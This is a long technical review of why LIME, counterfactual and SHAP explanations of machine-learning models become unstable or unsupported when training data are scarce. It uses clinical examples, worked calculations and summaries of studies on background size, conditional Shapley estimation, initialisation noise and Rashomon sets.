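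Impossible records don't distort LIME's explanation of the first model because that model is additive, meaning its score is the sum of a separate contribution from each feature. Garreau and von Luxburg proved that for such models, LIME's coefficient for each feature depends only on that feature's own contribution. The distortion occurs when features interact, as they usually do in decision trees and neural networks, which are also the models people most often need LIME to explain.

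The library's developers knew about this limitation early. In notes published with the code, Ribeiro (2016) listed better sampling for tabular data as future work and suggested "some form of conditional sampling". This would draw each feature conditional on the others, so that a male record would never be assigned a pregnancy.

### What scarcity adds

The share of perturbed points that describe pregnant men does not change with the size of the dataset, so Raza and colleagues' argument that perturbed points are more likely to be unrealistic when data are scarce needs qualification. Scarcity does make the problem worse in other ways.

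In a small dataset, it is hard to tell an impossible combination of feature values from a rare one. A combination found in 1% of patients has a 55% chance of being absent from a dataset of 60, but almost no chance of being absent from one of 6,000. A method that avoided every combination missing from the smaller dataset would therefore often exclude combinations that real patients have. People can rule out some combinations themselves, such as a pregnant man, but few could say whether a particular combination of insulin, blood pressure and BMI is impossible.

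Conditional sampling also requires estimating how the features depend on one another. Ten features have 45 pairwise correlations. If a true correlation is 0.5, its estimate has a standard error of about 0.12 with 40 records and 0.012 with 4,000. Correlations measure only the simplest kind of dependence and would not capture a rule such as "high insulin occurs only in patients with a high BMI".

A small dataset also constrains the model less. No amount of data will teach the model to score pregnant men, but many other perturbed points describe people who could exist. A large dataset would include patients similar to some of them, which would push the model towards the right scores. With a small dataset, the model has to extrapolate to nearly all of them, and LIME gives the extrapolated scores the same weight as scores based on hundreds of patients.

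### Counterfactuals with no real case behind them

LIME averages over thousands of points, so a few odd scores may have little effect. But a counterfactual explanation is a single point, so if the model's score there is arbitrary, the whole explanation is arbitrary too.

Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, proposed a test for whether training data supports a counterfactual. They call a counterfactual justified if a continuous path connects it to a correctly classified training record without the predicted class changing along the way. For example, if a high-risk woman receives a low-risk counterfactual, the low-risk region around it should include at least one training patient who really was low-risk. The counterfactual fails the test if it lies in an isolated region that the model labels low-risk but that contains no such patient.

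A black-box model does not reveal its regions directly, so Laugel and colleagues map them with queries:

1. They find the nearest training record that the model correctly assigns to the other class.
2. They fill the space around the patient, out to that distance, with random points and query the model at each one.
3. They keep the points that fall in the other class and link any that are close together, which sorts them into groups.
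4. A group that links to the real record is justified. For each remaining group, they search further out until it either links to another real record or stops growing. In the latter case it is unjustified.

They applied this to random forests of 200 trees on four datasets, and to a support vector machine on one of them. The middle column below gives the share of test inputs that had at least one unjustified point nearby.

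Laugel and colleagues then ran three counterfactual methods on the inputs most at risk, where at least a quarter of the nearby points in the other class were unjustified. The last column gives the range across the three methods.

| Dataset and model | Inputs with an unjustified point nearby | Counterfactuals that were justified, for high-risk inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers, forest | 41% | 63–70% |
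| Half-moons (artificial), forest | 37% | 67–83% |
| Boston housing, forest | 63% | 84–100% |
| Boston housing, support vector machine | 29% | 93–100% |
| Recidivism, forest | 81% | 94–98% |

Unjustified pockets were common, but the methods did not often produce counterfactuals in them. In the recidivism data, four out of five people had such a pocket nearby, yet at most 6% of the counterfactuals for the high-risk group were unjustified. In the iris data, the rate was much higher, at 30% to 37%. All of these rates would be lower if they included the lower-risk inputs.

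LORE, which is designed to change as few features as possible, did best. HCLS, which searches for a point that the model confidently assigns to the other class, did slightly better than Growing Spheres, which searches for the closest point. Laugel and colleagues suggest that moving further from the patient makes it easier to avoid the pockets. If so, the smallest change is not always the best one to report.

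A model's accuracy is a poor guide to whether it has these pockets. In one demonstration, a forest of three trees classified 98% of held-out half-moon points correctly but still had a square pocket containing no training records of the class it predicted there. A counterfactual method generated a counterfactual inside that pocket.

### Does scarcity cause unjustified counterfactuals?

Laugel and colleagues did not vary the number of training records, so their results cannot show whether scarcer data puts more inputs at risk of unsupported counterfactuals. The type of model clearly matters, since on the same housing data more than twice as many inputs were at risk with the forest as with the support vector machine.

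There are still good reasons to expect scarcity to make the problem worse. Laugel and colleagues suggest that the risk is higher for inputs far from the model's decision boundary, because the search covers a wider area. Having fewer records also widens the search, because the nearest record in the other class is usually further away.

A small sample can also make a reasonable counterfactual fail the test. Suppose a region contains 1% of all patients. A dataset of 100 patients has a 37% chance of including none from that region, compared with 0.004% for a dataset of 1,000. If the model happens to classify the region correctly, a counterfactual there describes a real kind of patient but may still fail because there is no record to connect it to.

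Passing the test is also limited evidence, because the test rules out isolated pockets but does not measure how far the counterfactual is from any real patient. Laugel and colleagues point out that logistic regression never produces unjustified counterfactuals, because its single flat boundary leaves all the points on each side connected. With a logistic regression fitted to only 20 patients, even a counterfactual describing a pregnant man with a glucose of 500 would therefore pass, provided that the model had correctly classified one real patient on the same side of the boundary.

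### Why density is a weak guide with few records

One remedy is to require counterfactuals to lie in well-populated regions. The simplest version keeps each feature within its range in the training data, as Wachter and colleagues did, but allows any combination of values within those ranges. A stricter version estimates the density of patients at each counterfactual and rejects those where the density is too low.

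A common estimator places a small bell curve K of width h over each of the n training records and averages their heights:

p̂(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ K_h(x − xᵢ)

A narrow curve makes the estimate depend on a few nearby records, while a wide one blurs the difference between regions with data and regions without. With many features and few records, no width works well. The table shows the typical error at the centre of the data, as a percentage of the true density, for independent normal features. The errors are calculated as if the analyst had found the best possible width.

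| Records | Error with 2 features | Error with 10 features |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 24% | 81% |
| 500 | 13% | 68% |
| 50,000 | 3% | 44% |

The centre is also the easiest place to estimate density. Counterfactuals tend to be near the boundary between two classes, where there may be fewer records. If the constraint uses only records from the counterfactual's target class, there are fewer still.

If the pregnant man is identical to a recorded pregnant woman except for his sex, he is 2 standard deviations from her, because switching a feature that splits patients evenly moves a record that far. In a dataset of 500 records with ten normally distributed features, a typical new patient is also about 2 standard deviations from the nearest record. The density estimate therefore gives little basis for accepting the real patient and rejecting the impossible one.

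A loose threshold would accept both, while a strict one would reject both, and the method could then return little except copies of training records. A doctor can rule out pregnant men with one line of code and no data, but someone has to think of every such rule in advance.

### When unsupported points are worth querying

Some researchers would say much of this criticism misses the point of explaining a model. In *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg write that matching the distribution of the data is "not so important", because the perturbed points are meant to explore the model's behaviour. On this view, if a model gives pregnant men a strange score, an explanation that avoided such points would leave out part of what the model does.

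This is a good argument when the purpose is to test the model. Hospital records contain errors, and a clerk who enters the wrong sex for a pregnant woman creates the record that looked impossible. A hospital may also use a model trained on patients unlike its own. A developer should want to know how the model behaves in both situations, and leaving out unsupported points would make the test less useful.

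The argument also works, up to a point, for a refused loan applicant who wants a different decision. An unjustified counterfactual is still correct about the bank's model, but it helps the applicant only if they can make the change and the bank keeps the same model in the meantime. An arbitrary pocket could easily disappear when the bank retrains the model on new data.

Laugel and colleagues argue that an explanation unrelated to any existing case would be useless, and possibly dangerous, to a physician using a diagnostic tool to learn about a disease or choose a treatment. They also conclude that no existing method is satisfactorily faithful to both the model and the data.

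Even for testing a model, LIME's coefficients are a poor way to report its behavior at unsupported points. In the pregnancy example, a coefficient of 0.15 could mean that the model gives every pregnant patient a slightly higher risk, or that it gives pregnant women a much higher risk and ignores pregnancy in men. A developer who wants to know how the model treats pregnant men can run it on some of those records and read the scores.

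## Shapley values and the estimated data distribution

Like LIME, SHAP queries the model with altered records, but it builds each one by combining some of the patient's own values with values from another person's record. The explanation therefore depends on whose records are used and how well they represent the patients the hospital might have seen.

### How a Shapley value is calculated

The rule that SHAP borrows from game theory is the Shapley value, with the features as players and the prediction as the payout. Let v(S) be the model's expected score when only the features in the set S are known. Feature j then receives

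φⱼ = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × (v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S))

where d is the number of features and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out j. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the members of S come before j. In other words, the formula reveals the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change in the expected score when j appears.

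Suppose a model uses only glucose and BMI. The average score is 0.35, and one woman's score is 0.80. Her expected score is 0.65 given only her glucose and 0.45 given only her BMI. Glucose therefore adds 0.30 if it is considered first and 0.35 if it is considered after BMI. Its Shapley value is the average of these, 0.325, and the same calculation gives 0.125 for BMI. The two values add up to 0.45, the difference between her score and the average score.

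Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that this is the only division that meets four conditions. The shares add up to the whole difference, features that always contribute equally get equal shares, a feature that never changes the value function v gets zero, and a feature's share for the sum of two models is the sum of its shares for each model. In the proof, v is given, but anyone explaining a prediction has to estimate it from data.

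The usual estimate uses a background dataset of B records:

v(S) ≈ (1/B) Σ f(the patient's values for S, record b's values for everything else)

To find the expected score given the woman's glucose, SHAP copies her glucose into every background record, queries the model on each, and averages the results. With ten features and 100 background records, covering every subset of features takes about 100,000 queries per patient. Kernel SHAP, the version for arbitrary models, saves time by sampling the subsets, which adds Monte Carlo error.

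### How error in the background reaches the explanation

In a linear model, revealing feature j changes the expected score by the same amount whichever features are already known. The Shapley value therefore reduces to the simple formula given earlier:

φⱼ = wⱼ(xⱼ − b̄ⱼ)

where wⱼ is the feature's weight and b̄ⱼ its background mean. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, prove the corresponding formula for the true mean, assuming independent features.

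When the background mean is estimated from B randomly drawn records, its error gives the attribution a standard error of wⱼσⱼ/√B, where σⱼ is the feature's standard deviation. The earlier example has a weight of 0.004 per unit of glucose, with a true mean of 120 and a standard deviation of 30. A patient with a glucose of 160 should get an attribution of 0.16, and one with a glucose of 125 should get 0.02.

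| Background records | Standard error | As a share of 0.16 | Chance of the wrong sign at glucose 125 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.024 | 15% | 20% |
| 100 | 0.012 | 8% | 5% |
| 400 | 0.006 | 4% | 0.04% |

Quadrupling the number of records halves the error. With 25 records, the error hardly matters for the patient with high glucose, but for the patient with slightly raised glucose, one background in five would produce an explanation in which her glucose lowers her risk.

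In a linear model, error from a shared background sample shifts every patient's glucose attribution by the same amount, so the difference between two patients' glucose attributions is still exact. Comparisons between one patient's glucose and BMI attributions are inexact because the two attributions have different errors.

The square-root rule also holds for other models, however complicated. Hentschel (2026), in *A Canonical Background Distribution for Shapley Attribution*, points out that the Shapley value for a whole background is the average of the values obtained by using each record as the only reference. An average of B independent draws has a standard error proportional to 1/√B. The size of the error at a given B depends on the model, since interactions between features can make the single-record values vary widely.

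### Redrawing the background in intensive care data

The SHAP documentation suggests that 100 randomly drawn training records are enough for the background dataset. Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022) tested this in *An Empirical Study of the Effect of Background Data Size*, using MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care admissions. They trained a small neural network on 31,442 admissions to predict death in hospital from 21 variables, and used SHAP to explain its predictions for another 13,476. They drew 100 random backgrounds at each of six sizes, from 100 records to 1,000, and recalculated the explanations with each one.

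By the square-root rule, the variance of the attributions should fall tenfold as the number of records rises from 100 to 1,000. The measured fall ranged from fivefold for heart rate to 23-fold for sodium, with a median of 13-fold. These results are reasonably close to the prediction, given that 100 redraws give only a rough estimate of each variance.

Yuan and colleagues also ranked the variables by the total size of their attributions over all patients. They split each ranking into quarters and, for every pair of rankings, measured the Jaccard overlap between corresponding quarters.

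| Background records | Top quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Bottom quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| 500 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.99 |

They concluded that SHAP ranks the most and least important variables more reliably than those in between, but did not explain why. Much of the pattern results from how the measure works, because a variable can leave the top quarter only by falling but can leave the second quarter by rising or falling.

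With 100 records, the top quarter of the ranking falls short of perfect overlap by 0.10 and the second quarter by 0.21. Variables that leave the top quarter enter the second, so about 0.10 of the second quarter's shortfall comes from the boundary between them. The remaining 0.12 or so comes from the boundary in the middle of the ranking, and the same rough calculation from the bottom two quarters also gives 0.12. The ranking is therefore only slightly less stable in the middle than near the top. It is most stable at the bottom, probably because a few variables hardly affect the predictions.

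The exact order of the variables was much less stable than which quarter each variable fell into. A stricter score, adapted from machine translation, measures whether neighbouring variables appear in the same sequence. It averaged 0.43 with 100 background records and only 0.64 with 1,000. A doctor can put some trust in a list of the most important variables, but much less in the claim that the third matters more than the fourth.

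Boulanger (2026), in *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support*, studied explanations of single predictions from a system that monitors cardiac intensive care patients and scores their risk of deterioration in five-minute windows. When the risk passes a threshold, the system selects the five features with the largest SHAP attributions, and a language model uses them to write a short explanation for the physician. Boulanger redrew the background ten times at each of five sizes and compared the resulting top-five lists.

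The average overlap was 0.776 with 25 background windows and 0.869 with 100. It rose by only 0.013 with 200 and fell with 500. Boulanger equates 0.869 with 4.65 shared features out of five, which fits the Jaccard measure. If no comparison differed by more than one feature, about two in five would differ.

Boulanger takes this as support for using 100 windows. However, ten redraws are too few to show whether the fall at 500 is real, and the gain from doubling a background is a weak predictor of the gain from a much larger increase. In Yuan and colleagues' data, the average overlap rose by only 0.011 between 100 records and 200, but by 0.056 between 100 and 1,000. The physician's message also includes only two features, and the top-five overlap does not measure how often those two change.

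Part of the measured stability comes from features that carry little information about the patient's body. Eight of the 86 features describe how staff documented and managed the patient, such as the time since the last nursing note. Their attributions varied by about 5% between redraws, compared with 23% for all features together, although Boulanger had expected them to be the least stable. One of these eight had the largest attribution in 42% of windows.

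Deterioration followed only 4.4% of the windows, so a random background of 100 windows would contain four or five such windows on average, and usually between one and nine. Suppose the model gives these windows an average score of 0.4 and all others 0.03. The average from which SHAP starts would be 0.034 if the background contained one of them and 0.063 if it contained nine. A patient with a score of 0.05 would be above the first average and below the second.

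Bachmann's *Efficient XAI* is the only one of these studies to use artificial data. It computed SHAP values on subsamples sized by Slovin's formula, a rule of thumb from survey research that gives a subsample of N/(1 + Ne²) for N records and a margin of error e. The values were stable for features in the middle of the ranking and less stable at the extremes, which looks like the reverse of the result from intensive care. The two may be compatible, because Bachmann's result concerns attribution values and the intensive care result concerns ranks. In a linear model, the feature with the largest typical attribution also has the largest error, but it can keep its rank if the next feature is far behind. This would not explain instability among the least important features.

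Bachmann also found that the method worked less well when the subsample was below 5% of the data. With a 5% margin of error, the formula gives a subsample that small only for datasets of more than 7,600 records. For a dataset of 500, it gives 222, or nearly half. The square-root rule doesn't predict a threshold at 5% of the data, since the error depends mainly on how many records the analyst draws and hardly at all on how many are left over. The threshold may therefore be specific to the simulated data.

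### When there are no more records to draw

All three studies drew small samples from larger datasets. An analyst who has a larger dataset can reduce the error by drawing a larger background, but this takes more computing time. Yuan and colleagues suggest using the whole training set where possible. A clinic with 200 patients can do this with almost no extra computing time, but the background will still contain only 200 patients.

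Redrawing the background is also misleading when the dataset is small. The table uses the glucose example again, for a clinic with 200 records. The middle column shows how much the glucose attribution would vary between random backgrounds drawn without replacement from those records. The last column shows the attribution's standard error as an estimate for the wider patient population.

| Background records | Variation between redraws | Error against the population |
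|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.015 | 0.017 |
| 100 | 0.008 | 0.012 |
| 150 | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| 200 | 0 | 0.008 |

When the background includes all 200 records, every redraw is identical, so the explanation looks stable, but the error has fallen only to 0.008. With 30,000 records to draw from, the two columns would be nearly equal, which is why the intensive care experiments could measure the error by redrawing. These figures cover only the background, not the differences that retraining would add.

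Choosing the background by a fixed rule has the same limitation. Hentschel argues that the question should determine the background. To explain why a patient's score differs from the average, he proposes comparing the patient with real people whose scores are close to the average. The rule always picks the same people from a given dataset, so it removes the random variation between backgrounds. But if the clinic kept the 20 patients nearest the average, the comparison would depend on those 20. Hentschel acknowledges that when few records are near the average score, the background must be small or include people further from it.

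### Marginal and conditional value functions

Copying a patient's glucose into other people's records ignores any relationship between glucose and the other features. This is the marginal value function, which some papers call interventional. The alternative is the conditional, or observational, value function, which averages the model's score over people who share the patient's known values:

- Marginal: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)], with the other features drawn from everyone
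- Conditional: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S], with the other features drawn from people like the patient

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional version, but simplified the calculation by assuming that the features are independent, which turns it into the marginal version.

The choice can greatly change an explanation. Suppose glucose and insulin have a correlation of 0.5, and a model does not use insulin. Its score is 0.35 plus 0.2 for every standard deviation of glucose above the mean. A woman who is two standard deviations above the mean in both glucose and insulin therefore has a score of 0.75.

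| Value function | Glucose | Insulin |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.40 | 0 |
| Conditional | 0.30 | 0.10 |

In the conditional version, knowing that her insulin is high raises the expected glucose by one standard deviation, which raises the expected score from 0.35 to 0.55. Insulin gets half of that increase because it precedes glucose in half of the orderings and adds nothing in the rest, where her glucose is already known.

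Supporters of the marginal version object that the conditional version gives insulin, which the model doesn't use, a quarter of the credit for her excess risk. Supporters of the conditional version object that the marginal version evaluates the model at points the data don't support, because a record that combines two people's values may not describe anyone. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (Olsen, Glad and colleagues, 2023) also cites an argument by Covert and colleagues that only the conditional version is consistent with the standard axioms of probability.

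Aas, Nagler and colleagues (2021) give an example of such records in *Explaining predictive models using Shapley values and non-parametric vine copulas*. They explained a model that predicts the age of abalones, a type of sea snail, from seven measurements of size and weight. Every pair of measurements had a correlation above 0.775. When they fixed the shell weight at a low value and drew the other measurements independently, many of the resulting records were far outside the range of real abalones.

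The disagreement can reverse an explanation even with plentiful data. Aas and colleagues (2019) explained a mortgage default model trained on 12,696 customers. For one customer, the same group of related features lowered the predicted risk most under the marginal version and raised it most under the conditional version. They regard the conditional explanation as more trustworthy and warn that the marginal method can be completely wrong when features are dependent. This judgement assumes that the conditional value is the correct target.

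Chen and colleagues' comparison of loan applicants with gene researchers suggests that the choice should depend on the explanation's purpose, which is probably the best resolution available. But each version also has a practical weakness in a small dataset. The marginal version needs only a background sample, but with few training records, more of its queries fall at points the training data don't support. The conditional version avoids many of those points if it has a good estimate of how the features depend on one another, which is hard to get from few records.

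### What the conditional version has to estimate

With ten features there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 subsets. The empty and full sets are easy, but each of the other 1,022 has its own conditional expectation. The analyst needs to know how the other nine features vary given glucose, how the other eight vary given glucose and BMI, and so on.

One way to make this manageable is to assume that the features follow a multivariate normal (Gaussian) distribution. Ten means, ten variances and 45 covariances, or 65 parameters in all, then determine every conditional distribution. The expected values of the unknown features U, given the known features S, are

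μ_U + Σ_US Σ_SS⁻¹ (x_S − μ_S)

where μ holds the means and Σ the covariances. The formula requires the inverse of Σ_SS, the covariance matrix of the known features. A covariance matrix estimated from n records has a rank of at most n − 1, so the full matrix for d features is singular, meaning that it has no inverse, whenever n does not exceed d. The formula itself fails for every subset with at least n known features. In a study of 1,000 genes in 60 patients, that includes almost all of them.

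The estimates become unreliable well before the formula fails. Suppose an analyst uses nine features to estimate the expected value of the tenth, and the normal assumption is correct. With 20 records, the variance of the estimation error is about 110% of the variance the nine features leave unexplained. This falls to 34% with 40 records and 2% with 500.

These errors can produce nonzero attributions for features that should get zero under both definitions. For example, suppose insulin is in fact unrelated to glucose, and the model still ignores it. The correlation estimated from 40 records has a standard error of about 0.16, which gives insulin a conditional attribution of 0 ± 0.03 in the example above. With 4,000 records, the error in the attribution falls to ± 0.003. The marginal version gives exactly zero at any sample size, because changing insulin never changes the score.

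An analyst can also avoid assuming a particular distribution. The empirical method, which Aas and colleagues proposed in 2019, fills in the unknown features from real training records and gives more weight to those whose known features resemble the patient's. Like local regression, it has difficulty with empty neighbourhoods. Widening the neighbourhood to compensate for scarce data brings the method closer to the marginal version, so the analyst gradually gives up the conditional explanation.

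Aas and colleagues found that, with 2,000 training records, the empirical method worked very well when few features were known, but methods based on the normal distribution did better when more were known. They therefore combined the two, using the empirical method for subsets of up to three features. In a test with ten skewed features, the combination had an average error of 0.20, compared with 0.31 for the empirical method alone and 1.18 for the marginal calculation. Only 175 of the 1,022 subsets have three features or fewer, so even with 2,000 records the best method relied on the normal distribution for the other 847.

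### How the estimators compare as data become scarce

In a 2021 study, Aas and colleagues trained a random forest on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 simulated records. Each record had ten dependent features drawn from a skewed distribution whose conditional distributions are known. They compared each method's attributions with the correct conditional attributions, and repeated the experiment 50 times for each of three strengths of dependence.

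Aas and colleagues' own method uses vine copulas, which build a joint distribution from relationships between pairs of features. With 10,000 records and strong dependence, the flexible version had about a fifth of the error of the best earlier method. With 100 records, most of that advantage disappeared. Even a version that assumed the correct family of distributions was only slightly better than its competitors, and when dependence was weaker, some simpler methods outperformed the flexible version. Aas and colleagues find this unsurprising, since the version with the correct family has up to 90 parameters to estimate. The marginal calculation was still unsuitable for approximating the conditional values.

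Olsen and colleagues compared a wider range of methods on eight simulated features, mostly with 1,000 training records, and then repeated the experiments with 100 and 5,000. The order of the methods was nearly the same at each size, except that assuming independence became more accurate relative to the other methods with 100 records and less accurate with 5,000.

In the insulin example, if the target is the conditional value, ignoring a correlation of ρ produces an error of 0.2ρ in insulin's attribution, regardless of the number of records. Estimating the correlation from n records produces a typical error of about 0.2/√n when ρ is small. An analyst therefore does better to ignore correlations weaker than about 0.16 with 40 records, or about 0.04 with 500. For strong correlations, such as those between the abalone measurements, even a rough estimate is much better than none.

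Olsen and colleagues recommend assuming a particular distribution when the analyst knows the data's distribution almost exactly. Otherwise, they favour either a flexible model of the data or a separate regression for each subset of features, which predicts the explained model's score from that subset. The regressions work best when their form is similar to that model's. The first recommendation is hard to follow with a small dataset, because checking the shape of a distribution also takes data. Their simulated features were normally distributed, which favoured the methods that assume a normal distribution.

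Olsen and Christensen (2026), in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, used TabPFN for these regressions. TabPFN is a neural network that was pretrained on more than 100 million synthetic datasets and can make predictions for a new dataset without further training. In simulations with 1,000 records, TabPFN was the best of the regression methods, and they report similar conclusions with 100 and 5,000 records.

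Olsen and Christensen's smallest real dataset has 332 training records of diabetes patients, with ten features. The true Shapley values are unknown for real data, so they measured the squared difference between the model's full prediction and each method's estimate of it from a subset of the features. A smaller difference is better, but no method can reach zero because a subset of the features cannot fully determine the prediction.

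| Method | Score on the diabetes data |
|---|---|
| TabPFN, one regression per subset | 0.125 |
| Linear regression, one per subset | 0.126 |
| Normal distribution | 0.127 |
| Random forest, one per subset | 0.143 |
| Independence (marginal) | 0.196 |

Accounting for dependence clearly improved the score even with 332 records, but the choice among the three best methods made almost no difference. TabPFN took about 12 minutes on a graphics processor, and the linear regressions took two seconds on an ordinary processor. The model being explained was also linear, so the result may reflect its match with the linear regressions more than the size of the dataset. The order changed on a wine dataset with 1,349 training records, where the model was a random forest. Random forest regressions scored 0.071 (lower is better), well ahead of TabPFN at 0.129 and linear regression at 0.146.

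## Why few data leave the model and its explanation undetermined

Even a perfectly faithful explanation describes only the model that training happened to produce. A small dataset usually allows many models that fit about equally well, and which one the hospital gets may depend on random numbers drawn before training. The explanation can then describe the model correctly and still be an arbitrary account of the disease.

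### Random starting weights that survive training

A linear model with fewer records than features gives an exact example. Suppose a hospital has records for two patients, with three features measured in standard deviations from the average. The first patient's glucose and insulin are both one standard deviation above average, her BMI is average, and her disease score is 0.4 above average. The second patient has average glucose and insulin, a BMI one standard deviation above average, and a disease score 0.1 above average. A linear model fits both records perfectly if

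w_glucose + w_insulin = 0.4 and w_BMI = 0.1

The data settle the weight on BMI, but for glucose and insulin they settle only the sum.

Gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks, starts from random weights and changes them in small steps that reduce the error. With squared error, each step changes a weight in proportion to the prediction error times the feature's value, summed over the records. Glucose equals insulin in both records, so each step changes their weights by the same amount, and the difference between the two weights never changes.

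| | Glucose | Insulin | BMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1, starting weights | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0 |
| Run 1, final weights | 0.4 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Run 2, starting weights | −0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Run 2, final weights | −0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

A linear model's gradient attributions are its weights. In the first run, glucose raises the score and insulin has no effect. In the second, insulin raises the score and glucose slightly lowers it. Both models fit the data perfectly, and each explanation describes its model exactly. SHAP has the same problem, because its attributions for a linear model are proportional to the weights.

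The models' predictions also differ for some patients. For a patient with glucose two standard deviations above average and all other measurements average, the first model predicts a score 0.8 above average and the second predicts 0.2 below average. This patient is an unsupported point because glucose and insulin never differ in the training data.

DeVore, Hanin and Petrova (2020), in *Neural Network Approximation*, give the general formula for the final weights:

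ŵ = w* + P w₀

Here w* is the smallest set of weights that fits the data, w₀ is the starting weights, and P keeps only the part of w₀ at right angles to every training record. *Predictive Model Degrees of Freedom in Linear Regression* (2021) points out that varying the starting weights can produce every linear model that fits the data exactly. The result extends beyond squared error because, as *Theory of Deep Learning III* (2018) explains, for a broad range of error measures each step is a combination of the training records and so cannot change the part of the weights at right angles to them. *Stochastic Gradient/Mirror Descent* (2018) proves that stochastic gradient descent, which uses one record at a time, also ends at the perfect fit closest to its starting weights.

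With d features and n independent records, the data cannot affect the weights in d − n directions. If the starting weights have the same random spread in every direction, training leaves an average of (d − n)/d of their squared size unchanged. For 60 patients and 1,000 genes, that is 94%.

A linear model doesn't need random starting weights. They can all start at zero, and most software for linear regression solves the equations directly. Neural networks do need random starting weights, because units that start identical would all learn the same thing. The formula is not exact for them, although DeVore and colleagues describe results showing that very wide networks train approximately like linear models. Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, found that the gradients of image classifiers fluctuate considerably with random initialisation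 and other randomness in training. The noise varied between explanation methods, but every method they tested, including LIME and SHAP, could produce qualitatively different attributions.

*Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (2024) notes that this sensitivity to training helps when debugging a particular network but hinders discovering something about a disease. The predictions may be unstable too. *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (Miller and Blume, 2026) reports materially different risk estimates for the same patient when only the randomness in training changes.

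### What regularisation adds

Regularisation penalises large or complicated models during training. The ridge penalty, which LIME also uses for its surrogate, shrinks weights even in directions the data cannot affect, so the influence of the random starting values disappears. With a very weak penalty, every run of the example ends with weights close to 0.2 for glucose, 0.2 for insulin and 0.1 for BMI.

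The explanation is now stable, but the hospital has learned nothing more about glucose or insulin. The equal split comes from the penalty, because the sum of squared weights is smallest when the two are equal. The split also depends on the units. Suppose the hospital records insulin in units half as large, so the first patient's value is 2 instead of 1. The same penalty now gives weights of 0.08 for glucose and 0.16 for insulin. Insulin contributes 0.32 of the patient's 0.4, or 80% instead of half, although nothing about her has changed.

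Another penalty, the lasso, may leave the split between glucose and insulin undetermined. It penalises the sum of the absolute weights, which is 0.4 for every split in which neither weight is negative.

DeVore and colleagues cite work that treats such a constraint as an assumption about the function being learned. If the assumption comes from physiology, it may well be sound. But if an analyst chose the penalty because it improved predictions, those predictions can't determine how to split 0.4 between two features that always move together.

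Regularisation can also make explanations of neural networks more stable. In *On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations*, Meyer, Ley and colleagues (2023) trained networks on life-expectancy data, then retrained them after adding more recent records. The average difference between the old and new gradients was 0.295 without weight decay, which works much like a ridge penalty, and 0.003 with the strongest weight decay they tried. Weight decay also shrinks the gradients, which may explain part of the drop, but on a credit dataset it improved agreement about the top five features as well.

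### More records than features

A hospital with 500 patients and ten features has enough records for a unique linear fit, so training to the end would remove the starting weights. The fit may still be poorly determined if features are strongly correlated. Suppose glucose and insulin have a correlation of 0.95, and the outcome is a yes-or-no diagnosis with a standard deviation of 0.48 around the model's prediction. The standard errors are

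combined effect: 0.48 × √(2 / (n(1 + 0.95)))

difference between the effects: 0.48 × √(2 / (n(1 − 0.95)))

| Records | Error in the combined effect | Error in the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.08 | 0.48 |
| 500 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| 4,000 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

With 40 records, the hospital can estimate the combined effect fairly well but can hardly tell which feature matters. Predictions for most patients depend mainly on the combined effect, so a model can predict well with far fewer records than a reliable explanation requires.

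The starting weights can also influence the final weights here if training stops early. Gradient descent learns the difference between the two weights 39 times more slowly than their sum (1.95/0.05). When it has removed 99% of the error in the sum, about 89% of the initial error in the difference remains.

### The Rashomon set

The models that predict about equally well on the same data form a Rashomon set. The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, which portrays a crime from four conflicting perspectives, and Leo Breiman brought it into statistics in 2001. If L(f) is the error of model f, and f* is the best model in a class F, the set is

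R(ε) = {f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε}

where ε is how much extra error the analyst will tolerate. In the two-patient example, even ε = 0 leaves infinitely many models.

Researchers can use the set to report a range instead of a single attribution. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024) describes a method by Fisher and colleagues that calculates a feature's importance in every model in the set and reports the lowest and highest values. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, point out that this range covers any model a user could choose if they insist on good predictions.

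The range can be wide even with unlimited data. In the glucose and insulin example, suppose the best model gives each feature a weight of 0.2, and the analyst accepts models with up to 1% more squared error. Glucose's weight can then be anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.35, as long as insulin's weight compensates. If the two features were uncorrelated, the range would be only 0.15 to 0.25. The pattern also appears in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019), where adding copies of useful features increased the number of good models but adding pure noise did not.

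Scarce data add to this by making it harder to rule models out. If two models disagree about 20% of patients, the difference between their accuracies has a standard error of about 4.5 percentage points when measured on 100 patients and 0.45 points on 10,000. With 100 patients, a gap of eight points could easily be due to chance. An analyst who wants the set to include every model that is good in the wider population therefore needs a larger tolerance when data are scarce. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) gives a tolerance that achieves this with high probability, and proves that the estimated set approaches the population's set as the sample grows. More data rule out models that looked good only by chance, but models that really are equally good still disagree.

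Researchers usually see only part of the set, because they find its members by retraining. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) reports that the number found depends on the dataset and on which part of training is random. Changing the initial weights often spread the accuracies more widely than changing the order of the training records, so fewer models fell within the tolerance.

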